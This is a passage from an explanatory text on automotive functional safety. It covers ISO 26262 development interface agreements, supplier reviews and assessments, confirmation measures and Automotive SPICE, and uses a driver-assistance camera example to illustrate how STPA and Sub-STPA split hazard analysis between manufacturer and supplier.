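The last part of the clause covers production, operation, service and decommissioning. It results in a documented agreement, which Gerstmayr recommends including in the DIA. In the example, the agreement could specify who must tell whom when production of the image chip moves to a different factory, or when workshops start reporting frozen pictures.

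### What the agreement has to contain

In Applied FuSa's *Development Interface Agreement* (2025), a podcast for safety engineers goes through the eleven things that the 2018 edition requires in a DIA:

1. The names of the safety managers on both sides.
2. The joint "tailoring" of the safety activities, meaning which of the standard's activities the two sides leave out or change, and why. If a supplier delivers only software, for instance, most of the hardware volume usually drops out.
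3. The activities that each side performs. Applied FuSa suggests referring to each company's written development process, with its version number, because the process may change after the signature.
4. The information and work products that they share, and how they distribute and review them.
5. Each side's type of responsibility for each activity, such as "responsible", "support", "inform" or "consult".
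6. The target values for random hardware failures. For the camera, these would include its 2.5 FIT.
7. The processes, methods and tools that the two sides need for working together, for example to exchange requirements or confidential designs.
8. Which side performs the safety validation, the final check that the safety concepts achieve the safety goals. This is usually the manufacturer, because it has the vehicle.
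9. The assessment activities for the supplier's work.
10. The plan for the supplier's assessment report.
11. Permission for an auditor whom the customer appoints to carry out audits at the supplier's premises.

Applied FuSa considers the three points about assessments and audits largely redundant, because the earlier ones already cover them.

In practice, most of the agreement is a long table. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) lists what Ford and a supplier settle for each document: who is responsible for it, how and when they exchange it, whether they share it in full or in a short version, and how thoroughly the other side reviews it. The five rows below are invented examples for the camera supplier's agreement, with months counted from the start of the project.

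| Activity | Camera supplier | Manufacturer | Exchange | Month | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the camera's technical safety requirements | Consulted | Responsible | Full document to the supplier | 3 | Supplier checks and accepts each requirement |
| Look for causes that could disable camera and radar together | Supports | Responsible | Supplier's list of power supplies, clocks and bought-in software | 10 | Manufacturer approves the list |
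| Calculate the camera's failure rate (target: 2.5 FIT) | Responsible | Informed | Summary to the manufacturer, full calculation on site only | 12 | Spot check |
| Insert faults into the image chip and time the "invalid" report (limit: 100 ms) | Responsible | Consulted on the choice of faults | Full test report to the manufacturer | 16 | Full technical review |
| Validate the braking goal in the vehicle | Supports with two engineers | Responsible | Results that concern the camera | 24 | For information |

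A real agreement would have many more rows. It would also need text outside the table to identify the safety managers and the tools.

### Who does what is open

Clause 5 requires companies to assign the work and record the result, but it does not oblige the manufacturer to write the camera's requirements or the camera supplier to calculate the camera's failure rate. Rossi notes that companies can assign even the hazard analysis to a supplier. According to Gerstmayr, the first edition required the supplier in that case to submit its analysis to the customer for verification. It also required whoever was responsible for developing the item to write the functional safety concept, and both sides had to agree to it.

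The main argument for this freedom is that projects differ. Gerstmayr describes one in which two large Tier 1 suppliers took part and the manufacturer developed some of the mechanical hardware itself. Another had no Tier 1 supplier. Instead, a system maker worked with an electronics supplier and a software firm. The subsystem's control unit ran 80 per cent of the application software, and the vehicle's ran the rest. A rule that gave all the software safety work to "the Tier 1 supplier" would have been useless in the second project. Rossi calls the lack of a prescribed split "almost a 'physiological' consequence" of safety emerging from the whole system, so no one can divide it up before knowing what the system is.

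It can also be practical to let a supplier do work that seems to belong to the manufacturer. Suppose a small car maker buys a complete motorway driving function from a supplier that has already sold it to three larger ones. The supplier has probably seen more of the function's hazards than the car maker has, so it may well draft a better hazard analysis, although it still needs the car maker's knowledge of the vehicle.

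But this freedom also makes it easy for two companies to comply with the standard in incompatible ways. Hamann, Sauler and colleagues recognized this danger in *Application of ISO 26262 in Distributed Development ISO 26262 in Reality* (2009), two years before the standard's first edition appeared. They wanted a standard flexible enough to suit different circumstances but strict enough that local interpretations would not make a complete safety case impossible. (A safety case is the structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.) Rossi gives the example of a subsystem whose safe state does not suit the vehicle's safety architecture. One such subsystem would be a camera that switches itself off after a fault when the driving software expects a report marked "invalid".

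Letting the parties choose how to divide the work also favours the side with more bargaining power. A large manufacturer can push analyses onto a small supplier that lacks the knowledge to do them, and a dominant chip maker can refuse to do analyses that its customers need. The parties would then write either outcome into the DIA.

On balance, a fixed split seems unworkable, and the arguments against letting companies choose their own split are better read as arguments for checking what they choose. The standard could do more to support such checks, because none of the agreement's eleven contents is a comparison with the project's other agreements. In the example, the manufacturer's four DIAs could each be complete while nobody is assigned to test what happens when the camera and the brakes fail within the same second. The manufacturer can find such a gap by checking all four against one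 list of activities, but it has to think of doing so itself.

### How agreements fail in practice

Most of what is known about failures comes from safety engineers and consultants who describe agreements they have seen. They give no counts, and some sell help with the problem, but they agree on several points.

DIAs are often finished too late. *The Development Interface Agreement playbook*, by the consultancy LHP, describes many DIAs that purchasing departments write and engineers review only after the companies have signed the contract. Applied FuSa recommends starting during the offer phase and finishing by the project's kick-off at the latest. By kick-off the supplier has already named a price, which doesn't cover tasks the agreement adds later. In *Development Interface Agreement*, Giangrande, a safety engineer at the testing company UL, thinks the hardware target values are probably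 the part companies leave out most often. If the camera supplier learns about its 2.5 FIT target only after it has chosen an image chip and designed the self-test, it may have to change both.

Giangrande favours a common template but has seen many customers send it out without considering what the particular supplier does. A software vendor may then receive rows about hardware metrics but not the row it needs. She adds that vague entries lead suppliers to guess, so they may do unnecessary work or deliver the wrong thing. By Applied FuSa's count, the usual template, a plain table of work products with a cover page, normally meets only six of the standard's eleven requirements. It lists documents but not activities, and usually shows who calculates the failure rates without giving the targets. It also leaves out other information the companies need to share, as well as the tools and methods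 for working together.

The standard's sentence about the DIA begins with "the customer and the supplier", which suggests a contract between two companies, and most agreements probably follow that pattern. Applied FuSa argues that one agreement can also cover several suppliers and the division of work among them. The search for shared causes in the sample table shows why this could help. The camera supplier promises a list of its power supplies and bought-in software, but the analysis can't be done without the same list from the radar supplier, which is not a party to the agreement and may have promised its list for month 15.

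A single hardware metric can involve four companies. According to Rossi, the manufacturer sets limits for the metrics, the Tier 1 supplier calculates their values, the chip maker has to provide detailed data about its chip, and a software vendor may supply a test routine that catches some of the faults. If the manufacturer lowers the camera's target from 2.5 to 2 FIT, the change may have to pass through three separate agreements before it reaches every company that can act on it.

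In Elektrobit's *The road to reliable collaboration*, Joel Thurlby describes a harder case, in which many software companies, the manufacturer's own teams and open-source communities build a vehicle operating system together. Thurlby writes that a DIA "will always have gaps" and should be a living document rather than a contract. A company could even use one to record its assumptions about how it will work with an open-source community. That record would be useful, but it would bind nobody because the community has not agreed to anything.

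Schedules also cause problems. Frese and colleagues describe a driver assistance system with a camera, a radar, brakes and an engine, much like the example here. The manufacturer and each supplier have their own milestones, and a document due at one company's milestone may depend on one that another company has not finished. Suppose the manufacturer fixes the hardware architecture in month 9, but the DIA sets month 12 as the due date for the camera's failure rate. If the rate turns out to be 4.5 FIT instead of 2.5, the cheapest remedies may no longer be available, even though everyone met their deadlines.

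Frese and colleagues propose that each supplier keep one list of all its safety documents, including those it never hands over. A second document shows which milestones depend on documents from other companies, and a monitoring sheet tracks each document's progress. The DIA then states when each document is due and how mature it must be by then. According to the paper, pilot projects in chassis electronics and driver assistance applied the process successfully. The paper does not report whether delays or errors became less frequent, so the case for the process is mainly theoretical.

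Finally, requirements change after the agreement is signed. It is not uncommon for a manufacturer to revise its safety requirements. When it does, according to three industry experts in a focus group for *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019), the supplier receives a new document, updates its requirements database and the links between requirements by hand, and works out how the change affects the design. LHP lists a missing procedure for changing the DIA among the four most common faults at audits. Without one, the auditor and the engineers may be using different versions.

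In China, a gap in the agreement may soon hold up a car's approval. Three new mandatory standards, on emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving, require a review of the functional safety documents for market access, alongside track and road tests. The standards contain no clauses about chips, but reviewers trace the safety requirements from the vehicle down to the chips. According to 董 (2026), *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考*, an article from China Automotive News, the DIA used to resemble a technical annex to the commercial contract but now has to state who delivers what, who confirms it and how thoroughly. In the article, the safety team at the chip maker Novosense recommends using the DIA this way. The team also expects companies to evaluate every design change or move to a new production line for its effect on the vehicle's safety argument, which makes the last part of clause 5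 more important than its position suggests.

### The third edition

On 14 October 2026, ISO opened ballots on the formal draft of the new Part 8 and on Part 10, the volume of guidelines. The catalogue entry for the Part 8 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), gives the voting period as 12 weeks, so it ends on 6 January 2027.

This is about a year earlier than in Omnex's timetable, so publication may also come sooner than the firm expected, although the catalogue entry contains no publication date.

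The draft's scope lists the same twelve supporting processes as the 2018 edition, starting with "interfaces within distributed developments", so the subject stays in Part 8. The public entry does not show whether the committee has changed clause 5's eleven contents of the DIA or its wording that suggests only two parties.

Observers mostly expected the new edition to address topics other than the division of work between companies. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* discusses systems that have to keep working after a fault, and hazards that arise without one. Omnex names five gaps for the committees to close, among them the validation of machine learning and the handover from car to driver, but none of them concerns this division. One of Ward's questions from 2024, how to integrate a newer ISO document on complex existing software such as Linux, could affect it indirectly.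 No supplier wrote Linux to a car maker's order, so there may be no one to sign a DIA for it, and someone in the supply chain has to take over the safety work that a supplier would normally do.

### Agreements for SOTIF and cybersecurity

A development interface agreement (DIA) under ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A camera supplier also needs to know what the manufacturer expects of a camera that is working properly but facing a low sun. ISO 21448 covers such cases.

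*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that, under that standard, a supplier that knows only part of the final system works from assumptions about which weaknesses matter and how often each may occur. Clause 4.4.3 requires the manufacturer to establish, when it integrates the part, whether those assumptions hold for the whole vehicle. For instance, the camera supplier might assume that glare may hide a vehicle from its software at most once in 1,000 hours of driving. Only the manufacturer can judge whether the radar makes that rate acceptable. Putting such figures next to the FIT targets in the DIA would be sensible, because the same engineers will probably need both. The revision of ISO 21448 is further behind, and Omnex expects its formal draft in the last quarter of 2028.

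ISO/SAE 21434, which covers deliberate attacks, requires a separate *cybersecurity interface agreement*. Its purpose is almost the same as that of clause 5. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), which describes a draft of the standard, says the agreement should define the interactions, dependencies and responsibilities of customers and suppliers. Motional's *Yours Mine and Ours AVCDL and Cybersecurity Interface Agreements* quotes the official definition, "agreement between customer and supplier concerning distributed cybersecurity activities", and describes it as accurate but unsatisfying.

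A template from the German car industry association VDA is more concrete. Like a DIA, it lists work products, assigns each to the supplier, the customer or both, and specifies how it is exchanged. For example, the supplier gives the customer a short version of its cybersecurity assessment report and shows the full report only at its own site. The template also has a row for the "triggers" of security monitoring, where the two sides agree on how much information is enough to treat something as an incident.

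The agreements can affect each other. If the camera supplier must deliver a security patch within 30 days of an incident, and the patch slows the camera's self-test, the camera may exceed the 100 ms limit in the DIA. The engineers who approve the patch may never have seen that limit unless one agreement refers to the other.

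## Joint reviews and supplier assessments

Under the sample agreement for the camera, the manufacturer receives a summary of the failure-rate calculation and can see the full version only at the supplier's site. The manufacturer's engineers may have a single day there to assess it, and the rest of the 10 FIT budget depends on their judgement.

### Four grades of access

A supplier can hand over a full document, hand over a summary, show the full document at its own site, or withhold it. Companies often combine a summary with an on-site viewing of the full document. The cybersecurity template from the German car industry association, VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), shows how common this combination is. It has 42 rows, one for each work product under ISO/SAE 21434, and most specify how the two sides exchange the document.

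| Exchange | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full document delivered | 2 | The interface agreement itself, the cybersecurity specifications |
| Short version delivered, full version shown on site | 34 | Threat analysis, coding guidelines, test reports |
| Short version only | 3 | Vulnerability analysis |
| No entry | 3 | Sources and triggers for security monitoring |

The specifications are an exception, and VDA recommends sharing them in full because both sides have to approve them, but warns that technical restrictions may hinder this. The short version of the cybersecurity case summarises the evidence that the supplier has taken the measures its customer requires, and explains why the remaining risk is not unreasonable. Anyone who wants to check that the evidence supports this conclusion has to visit the supplier.

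The restrictions apply in both directions. The manufacturer's own threat analysis is one of the 34, and the supplier is supposed to check it against a generic analysis of its own part. The camera supplier would have to work from a short version or travel to the manufacturer.

Frese and colleagues suggest that the DIA should at least name the documents that stay inside one company. The manufacturer then knows that these documents exist and can ask for one if a problem elsewhere makes it relevant.

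A sensible rule would be to choose the grade according to how the manufacturer needs to use the document. A visit may be enough if the manufacturer's engineers only need to be convinced that the supplier did a test properly. A visit is poorly suited to the camera supplier's list of power supplies and bought-in software, because someone has to compare that list line by line with the radar supplier's.

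### A joint review, from preparation to closed finding

The German car industry also has a model, Automotive SPICE, for rating how well companies develop electronics and software. Version 3.1, in *Automotive SPICE PAM* (2023) from VDA's quality management centre (VDA QMC), includes a process called "joint review", which is meant to maintain a common understanding of progress against the agreement and of what still needs to be done. The parties hold management and technical reviews throughout the project, preferably at milestones. Early reviews may examine the customer's requirements, and later ones the implementation.

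The process has eight general practices. Here is how they might work for the camera's failure-rate calculation, with invented details.

The two safety managers first agree on the date, scope, participants and place, and on what will count as a problem. Normally the supplier would then distribute the material, but in this case it can send only the summary and an agenda. The full calculation has 400 rows, one for each way a component can fail. The manufacturer's engineers ask to see the 10 rows that contribute most to the total, plus 20 others they will pick on the day.

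The manufacturer sends its safety manager and a hardware engineer. The supplier brings its own safety manager, the engineer who did the calculation and a specialist in the image chip's self-test. Without the specialist, the supplier would probably have to answer many of the visitors' questions after the meeting.

At the meeting, the supplier shows the calculation. The improved self-test catches 95 per cent of the image chip's 45 FIT of dangerous failures, which leaves 2.25 FIT. The hardware engineer asks for the evidence behind the 95 per cent. According to the test report, the supplier inserted 200 faults and the self-test caught 190. However, none of the 200 was in the memory that holds the finished picture, and this memory accounts for a fifth of the dangerous failures. The specialist estimates that the self-test catches only 75 per cent of those. The overall figure would then be 91 per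 cent, and the camera would have 4.05 FIT, above the permitted 2.5.

The record of the finding might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Document | Failure-rate calculation, version 3.2, seen at the supplier's site |
| Sample | 10 largest contributors and 20 other rows, out of 400 |
| Finding | No test evidence for faults in the picture memory |
| Possible effect | Camera exceeds its 2.5 FIT |
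| Action | Supplier extends the self-test to the memory and repeats the fault insertion |
| Priority and deadline | High, six weeks |
| Condition for closing | Manufacturer has seen the new test report, and the camera still reports a fault within 100 ms |

The record has to identify the document and the problem precisely without revealing the chip's design. It goes to everyone affected, including whoever at the manufacturer maintains the failure-rate budget.

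Six weeks later, the supplier reports that it has finished. The finding stays open until the manufacturer has seen the new results and someone has checked the time limit, because a longer self-test could use up the 100 ms. The safety managers then close it and record the new version number of the calculation. VDA QMC requires the parties to track each action to closure, but leaves the criteria for resolving a problem to them. If they have set none, an action may be closed only because the supplier says it is finished.

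The joint review is no longer a separate process in Automotive SPICE. Slides from VDA QMC (2022) list it among eleven processes that version 4.0 removes, and give redundant content as one reason for the revision. The joint review's steps are still a useful checklist, and some remain in the model's process for monitoring suppliers.

### How Ford assesses a supplier

While a joint review covers one document or a few, the method Frese and colleagues developed at Ford covers everything a supplier produces for the project. It uses the document list, milestone dependencies and monitoring sheet from the previous section to plan a *supplier safety assessment*. The manufacturer appoints an assessment team, and the supplier has to give the team access to its information and tools.

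Frese and colleagues recommend that the team examine the product's engineering documents as well as process descriptions and presentations. A supplier may have an excellent written process that the camera project never followed.

The team can compare each of the manufacturer's technical safety requirements with the supplier's matching requirement to make sure the supplier has understood it. Suppose the manufacturer requires the camera to mark its report invalid within 100 ms of a fault, but the supplier's engineers have written "within 100 ms of detecting a fault". Since the self-test runs every 80 ms, the real delay could be 180 ms. For the more detailed hardware and software requirements, and for the tests, the team may limit itself to spot checks, which are meant to show that the supplier is capable of such work.

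The team uses the milestone dependencies to help decide what to examine first, because it has to check a document before the manufacturer relies on it for one of its own milestones. A document is final only when its owner has completed the content and someone else has reviewed it.

The technical details go into an assessment report, and the status of each document goes into the monitoring sheet. The sheet has one row per document and one column for each of the supplier's milestones. A "C" means that the supplier has completed the reviews that ISO 26262 requires, and an "SR" means that the manufacturer has done a spot check. If there is a finding, the entry refers to the relevant section of the report. The manufacturer can see which documents its own people have not checked. However, an "SR" does not show how much of a document the team checked, and the supplier, rather than the manufacturer,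 fills in the sheet.

The pilot projects suggest that a manufacturer and its suppliers can work this way on real products. Frese and colleagues do not report how many problems the assessments found, or how many later turned up in documents marked "SR". The second number would be a better measure of the spot checks' value. Ford had not yet evaluated the process across the company when the paper appeared.

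### Confirmation measures in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 has its own checks, called *confirmation measures*. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, an article from a Chinese series on electric parking brakes, explains the three kinds.

| Measure | What it examines | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation review | A key document, such as the hazard analysis, safety plan or safety case | Does the document meet the standard's requirements? |
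| Functional safety audit | The processes that the project follows | Does the project do what its safety plan and the standard call for? |
| Functional safety assessment | Documents, processes and the safety measures themselves | Does the product achieve functional safety? |

Only the assessment covers whether the safety measures are suitable and effective. An auditor could find that the camera supplier planned, reviewed and documented its self-test exactly as required, even though the test never checks the picture memory. For simple projects, a company can combine the three measures. Planning for the assessment should start no later than system-level development, and the assessor should work in stages and finish before the product's release for production.

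The person who checks must have some independence from the people who did the work. The standard has four degrees:

- **I0:** The company should carry out the measure, and if it does, someone other than the author has to do it.
- **I1:** Someone other than the author has to do it.
- **I2:** Someone from another team has to do it, with a different direct superior.
- **I3:** Someone from another department or organisation has to do it, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product.

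The required degree rises with the ASIL.

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, describes the usual order of the checks. Colleagues on the same project first review the documents. An auditor, perhaps from the quality department, then examines the processes. Finally, the assessor judges the whole, typically relying on the results of the reviews and audits. The assessor mainly considers whether the company has met the objectives of the standard's clauses, using individual requirements as indicators. This fits ISO (2018), which lists "objective oriented confirmation measures" among the changes in the second edition's volume on safety management.

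*Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compares these rules with DO-254, the aviation standard for electronic hardware, and finds ISO 26262 equally strict about independence in confirmation measures. However, ISO 26262 does not require independence for ordinary verification, which the paper gives as one reason why it provides less assurance there than DO-254. An assessor who relies on the earlier verification reviews may therefore be relying on close colleagues of the person whose work was reviewed.

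When several companies share the work, each measure can take place at more than one level. In the example, another department of the camera supplier could review the camera's safety plan and safety analyses, and an auditor appointed by the manufacturer could inspect the supplier's processes. The manufacturer still needs an assessment of the complete motorway function, regardless of who assesses the camera. The assessor of the complete function will have four supplier reports to read, and the most important thing to examine is the gaps between them, because each supplier's assessor has seen only one part.

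### Supplier monitoring in Automotive SPICE

The confirmation measures concern safety. Automotive SPICE deals with development in general, and its process "ACQ.4 Supplier Monitoring" covers the routine contact between the two companies. In the latest draft, VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM 4.1 Preview* (2026), the process has five practices:

1. Agree on joint activities, interfaces, responsibilities and the information to exchange, including the type and frequency of meetings, status reports and reviews.
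2. Exchange the agreed information.
3. Review the supplier's development documents with the supplier, including technical aspects, problems and risks.
4. Review the supplier's progress on schedule, quality and cost, and track open measures until they are closed.
5. Act when the supplier misses an agreed objective, or negotiate a new objective and record it in the agreement.

The last practice lets the parties solve a problem by changing the target. If the camera cannot get below 4 FIT, the manufacturer may accept 4 FIT and amend the agreement. Both companies would have followed the process, but the car is no safer unless the manufacturer has found the missing 1.5 FIT elsewhere in its budget.

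An assessor rates each process from Level 0 ("incomplete") to Level 5 ("innovating"). Level 1 means that the process achieves its purpose, and Level 2 that the company also plans, monitors and adjusts it. The threshold for Level 1 is fairly low, at more than 50 per cent of what the process calls for. Level 2 requires more than 85 per cent of this, plus more than 50 per cent on two further attributes, the management of the work and of its documents. A manufacturer that holds all its review meetings but often loses track of the open measures might reach Level 1 but miss Level 2.

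This rating applies to the customer's monitoring, not to the supplier's product. The customer can itself be a supplier who buys from others. Car manufacturers mainly use Automotive SPICE to assess their suppliers, so in the example the rating would probably show how well the camera supplier monitors the maker of its image chip. This is useful to the manufacturer, which has no contract with the chip maker. But a high rating is little evidence that the chip's failure rates are correct.

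### What a spot check can miss

The engineers in the example found the problem with the picture memory because they looked at the largest contributors first. Random sampling would have been less reliable. Suppose four of the 400 rows contain a serious error. If the engineers pick 20 rows at random, they have an 81 per cent chance of picking none of the four. To have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one, they would have to check 211 rows, more than half the document.

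Checking the largest contributors finds errors only in rows that already look important. If an engineer types 0.2 FIT instead of 20, the row drops far down the list. Omitted components are even harder to find, because no sample of the existing rows can include them. To find them, engineers have to start from another source, such as the circuit diagram, and check that its components appear in the calculation.

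The spot checks in the Ford method are meant only to show that the supplier can do this kind of work. A few good examples are reasonable evidence if the same team produced the rest in the same way. They are weaker evidence if the camera supplier bought its self-test from another company, or if it knew in advance which examples the visitors would choose.

On-site inspection also makes it difficult to compare documents from different suppliers. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers see the camera's circuit diagram in one city in month 10 and the radar's in another city in month 15. Both sensors contain the same type of voltage regulator from the same factory, which could be a shared cause of failure. The engineers will notice this only if they wrote down the part number on the first visit, when they had no special reason to. The manufacturer could reduce the risk of missing shared causes by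 asking every supplier the same questions about them and getting the answers in writing, even where it cannot keep the diagrams.

### Software that changes every week

Milestone reviews suit hardware, which changes slowly, better than frequently updated software. If a camera supplier delivers new software every week and holds a technical review with the manufacturer every three months, thirteen releases pass between reviews. If a finding takes six weeks to close, the manufacturer checks the correction in software that has changed six times since the review.

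VDA QMC lets the parties decide how often to review documents, asking only that they do so "on the agreed regular basis". If they agreed on weekly reviews, two engineers who spent one day a week at each of the four suppliers would have one day a week left for other work.

Reviews would probably work better if their timing depended on what has changed. Automotive SPICE already calls for every release to have a unique identification and a note on its key characteristics. The camera supplier could add which safety requirements the change affects, and the manufacturer would ask for a review only when a release affects one. The supplier would have to recognise such changes, though. A programmer who improves the picture quality may not realise that the new routine takes 15 ms longer and delays the "invalid" report. An automatic test of the 100 ms limit on every release would catch a delay that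 breaks the limit, and the supplier could send the result without revealing any code.

The engineers could instead use the quarterly review to take a sample of the changes that the supplier had classified as harmless and check whether they were. Updates after the start of sales remain difficult for the formal assessment, because ISO 26262 expects it to be complete before the release for production.

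### What an outside certificate adds

A supplier can also hire an outside firm to check its work. One such firm, DNV, offers staff for all three confirmation measures, according to its service page *ISO 26262*. European Accreditation defines a third-party assessment as one by a body independent of both the supplier and the customer.

The camera supplier may be willing to show an outside assessor a design that it would not show a manufacturer that develops its own cameras. One assessment can also serve several customers, who would otherwise each send a team to review the same documents. Another department of the supplier can satisfy I3, but its staff still work for a company that wants to sell the camera. An outside firm avoids that conflict of interest, but it still has a reason to keep the supplier satisfied if the supplier is paying.

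The certificate is less official than its name suggests. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that there is no certification for car equipment as such, and that the new vehicle model has to conform to national and international rules. There was also no established qualification for assessors when ZVEI published its guideline in 2020. The industry relied on assessors' experience and reputation, and manufacturers neither required nor expected assessment firms to be accredited. Automotive SPICE, by contrast, has a training and registration scheme for its assessors.

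A certificate also covers only what the assessor examined. A certificate for the camera under ISO 26262 might confirm that the camera marks its report invalid within 100 ms of a fault. It would not show that the manufacturer's software responds correctly to a report marked invalid, or that the camera can recognise a grey lorry against a low sun. It may also not apply to software the supplier delivered after the assessment.

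The manufacturer should therefore ask for the report behind the certificate. The report should identify the version and documents the assessor examined, and any conditions. The manufacturer's staff may have to visit the supplier to read it.

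## Splitting the hazard analysis between manufacturer and supplier

A hazard analysis requires knowledge of both the vehicle and its parts, but neither the manufacturer nor its suppliers will share everything they know with the others.

### What each side keeps to itself

In the motorway example, the manufacturer and the camera supplier would probably withhold the following from each other.

| Information | Who holds it | Likely reason for secrecy | What the other side cannot do without it |
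|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the motorway function | Manufacturer | It reveals a future product, and the supplier also works for competitors | Tell which hazards the camera could contribute to |
| List of traffic scenarios | Manufacturer | Collecting them takes years of driving | Check that the camera copes with all of them |
| Designs of the radar, computer and brakes | Manufacturer, in part | It has promised those suppliers confidentiality | See whether another part makes up for the camera's weaknesses |
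| Architecture of the camera | Camera supplier | A competitor could copy it | Look for causes that the camera shares with other parts |
| Recognition algorithms | Camera supplier | They are the main thing it sells | Predict which objects the camera will miss |
| Failure data from earlier products | Camera supplier | They could weaken its position in price talks or a dispute over a recall | Check the promised failure rate |

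*On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2023) attributes this confidentiality to competition, law and business interests. Some information gaps are unintentional. For example, a Tier 2 supplier may lack the function's definition because its customer, a Tier 1 supplier, never received it. The manufacturer's engineers can see some of the camera supplier's confidential information by visiting, but they can't easily build a model from documents they have to leave behind.

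### The four steps of STPA

This secrecy is a particular problem for methods that look for danger in how parts work together. One such method is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two older methods focus on failures. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers work out what happens if each part fails. In fault tree analysis, they work back from a hazard to its causes. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) explains that STPA treats safety as a problem of control, and therefore also covers dangerous situations in which nothing has failed. An example is a working camera that misses a lorry in low sun. According to Nouri and colleagues, both ISO 21448 and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping recommend STPA.

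The method has four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then turn each hazard into a constraint. For the braking hazard, this would be much the same as the safety goal.
2. **Model the control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. In the example, the driving software sends commands to the brake system, which acts on the wheels, and the camera and radar send back information about the road. The person in the driver's seat can overrule the software and so belongs in the diagram too.
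3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be dangerous.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analysts work out what could cause each unsafe control action, and what could stop a correct command from having its effect.

For the command "brake", the third step might produce these results:

| Pattern | Unsafe control action |
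|---|---|
| The command is missing | The software does not brake for a slower lorry |
| The command itself causes a hazard | The software brakes hard on a clear road, with another car close behind |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software starts to brake when the lorry is only 30 metres away |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The software releases the brakes while the car is still closing in on the lorry |

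In the fourth step, the analysts would look for everything that could make the software treat the lane as clear. The camera's picture may have frozen, or the sun may be shining into the lens. The software may also discard a correct radar report because the camera has not confirmed it, even though both sensors are working well. The analysts would then consider cases where the software commands the brakes but the car doesn't slow enough, perhaps because the stability control is using the same brakes for something else.

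These lists grow quickly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

### One diagram for everyone

Analysts who follow the *STPA Handbook*, the method's main guide, can start with a coarse diagram in which the camera is a single box, then gradually replace each box with its contents. Nouri and colleagues point out that this ends in one flat diagram of the whole system, with no closed boxes left.

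The standard method needs such a diagram for its fourth step. In the example, the analysts trace the information back to find out why the software treated the lane as clear. They go from the driving software to the camera's list of objects, then to the recognition software and the image chip. These parts belong to the manufacturer, the camera supplier and the chip maker. If one company refuses to disclose how its part works, the analysts have to stop there or guess.

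Even if companies had no secrets to protect, a shared diagram would be awkward to use. Filling it in takes experts in every technology, most of whom can contribute to only a small part of it. Nouri and colleagues mention a study of a machine-learned pedestrian detector whose diagram also had to include the actuators and driver displays. Whenever one company changes its part, all the others have to check whether the change affects theirs. One expert Nouri and colleagues interviewed thought this degree of openness was possible only for "open source projects".

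### Fourteen experts in early 2023

Nouri and Törner of Volvo Cars and Berger of the University of Gothenburg interviewed 14 safety experts between January and March 2023. The experts had worked at manufacturers or suppliers and averaged 15 years in the car industry and 12 in safety. Each interview took one to two hours. The researchers played recorded explanations so that every expert heard the same ones, and the interviewer put off any question that might influence the answers until the end. They grouped an answer under an option only if the expert clearly agreed with that option and confirmed this.

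The first questions tested the researchers' own assumptions about what companies share.

| Finding | Experts |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer and supplier do not have full technical transparency | 12 of 14 |
| The supplier of a subsystem does not receive the definition of the item or function | 12 of 14 |
| The supplier has access only to requirements and information about its own part | 11 of 14 |
| The supplier's analysis should include only the subsystem it is responsible for | 11 of 14 |
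| Suppliers usually lack the full list of scenarios | 8 of 14 |

From these answers and the existing literature, Nouri and colleagues derive five challenges for companies that want to use STPA together:

1. **The terms do not match.** What STPA calls the "system" is the "item" in ISO 26262. Published guidelines even disagree about where unsafe control actions belong. Some treat them as part of finding hazards, but Nouri and colleagues assign them to the safety concept, because the commands in question come from components while hazards belong to the whole vehicle.
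2. **The method has no closed modules.** Everyone has to see everything, as described above.
3. **The supplier cannot identify hazards.** It would need the function's boundaries and the scenarios.
4. **The supplier cannot model the whole item.** It knows too little about the other parts.
5. **The two sides' results do not connect.** The four levels of requirement in ISO 26262 call for at least three levels of analysis, and automated driving can involve more than five levels. By their account, STPA supports at most two.

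The interviews support the second, third and fourth challenges. The evidence for the other two comes from the literature alone.

For the last question, the experts first received some training in STPA with a manufacturer's example. They then saw two ways for a Tier 2 supplier to analyse a camera-based object detection system, without being told which was which: standard STPA and the researchers' own adaptation, *Sub-STPA*. They could recommend either one, both or neither, and 11 of the 14 recommended Sub-STPA.

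### Sub-STPA on a camera

In Sub-STPA, each company diagrams only its own part. At the top level, the manufacturer treats the whole automated driving system as a closed box and studies how it interacts with the driver and others outside it. One level down, the manufacturer analyses how the subsystems work together. The supplier then analyses the inside of its own subsystem.

Suppose that the manufacturer has given the camera supplier requirement CAM-12: "The camera reports the distance to each vehicle ahead." The supplier's analysis could go like this:

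1. **Inherit the requirement.** The supplier does not look for hazards. It starts from CAM-12, which the manufacturer has already linked to the safety goal.
2. **Model its own parts.** The supplier draws the image chip and the recognition software. Everything else becomes one surrounding "process" that sends light into the lens and receives the list of objects. (Nouri and colleagues describe the surroundings of their vision subsystem in the same way.)
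3. **Look for unsafe outputs.** The supplier applies the four patterns to the list of objects. The software might omit a lorry, report one that isn't there, report one half a second late, or drop one from the list too soon.
4. **Look for causes.** The software deletes any object that it has not recognised in three consecutive pictures, and the shadow of a bridge can hide a lorry's outline for four. The supplier therefore writes requirement CAM-12.3: "Keep an object in the list for at least ten pictures after the last recognition, and mark it as uncertain."

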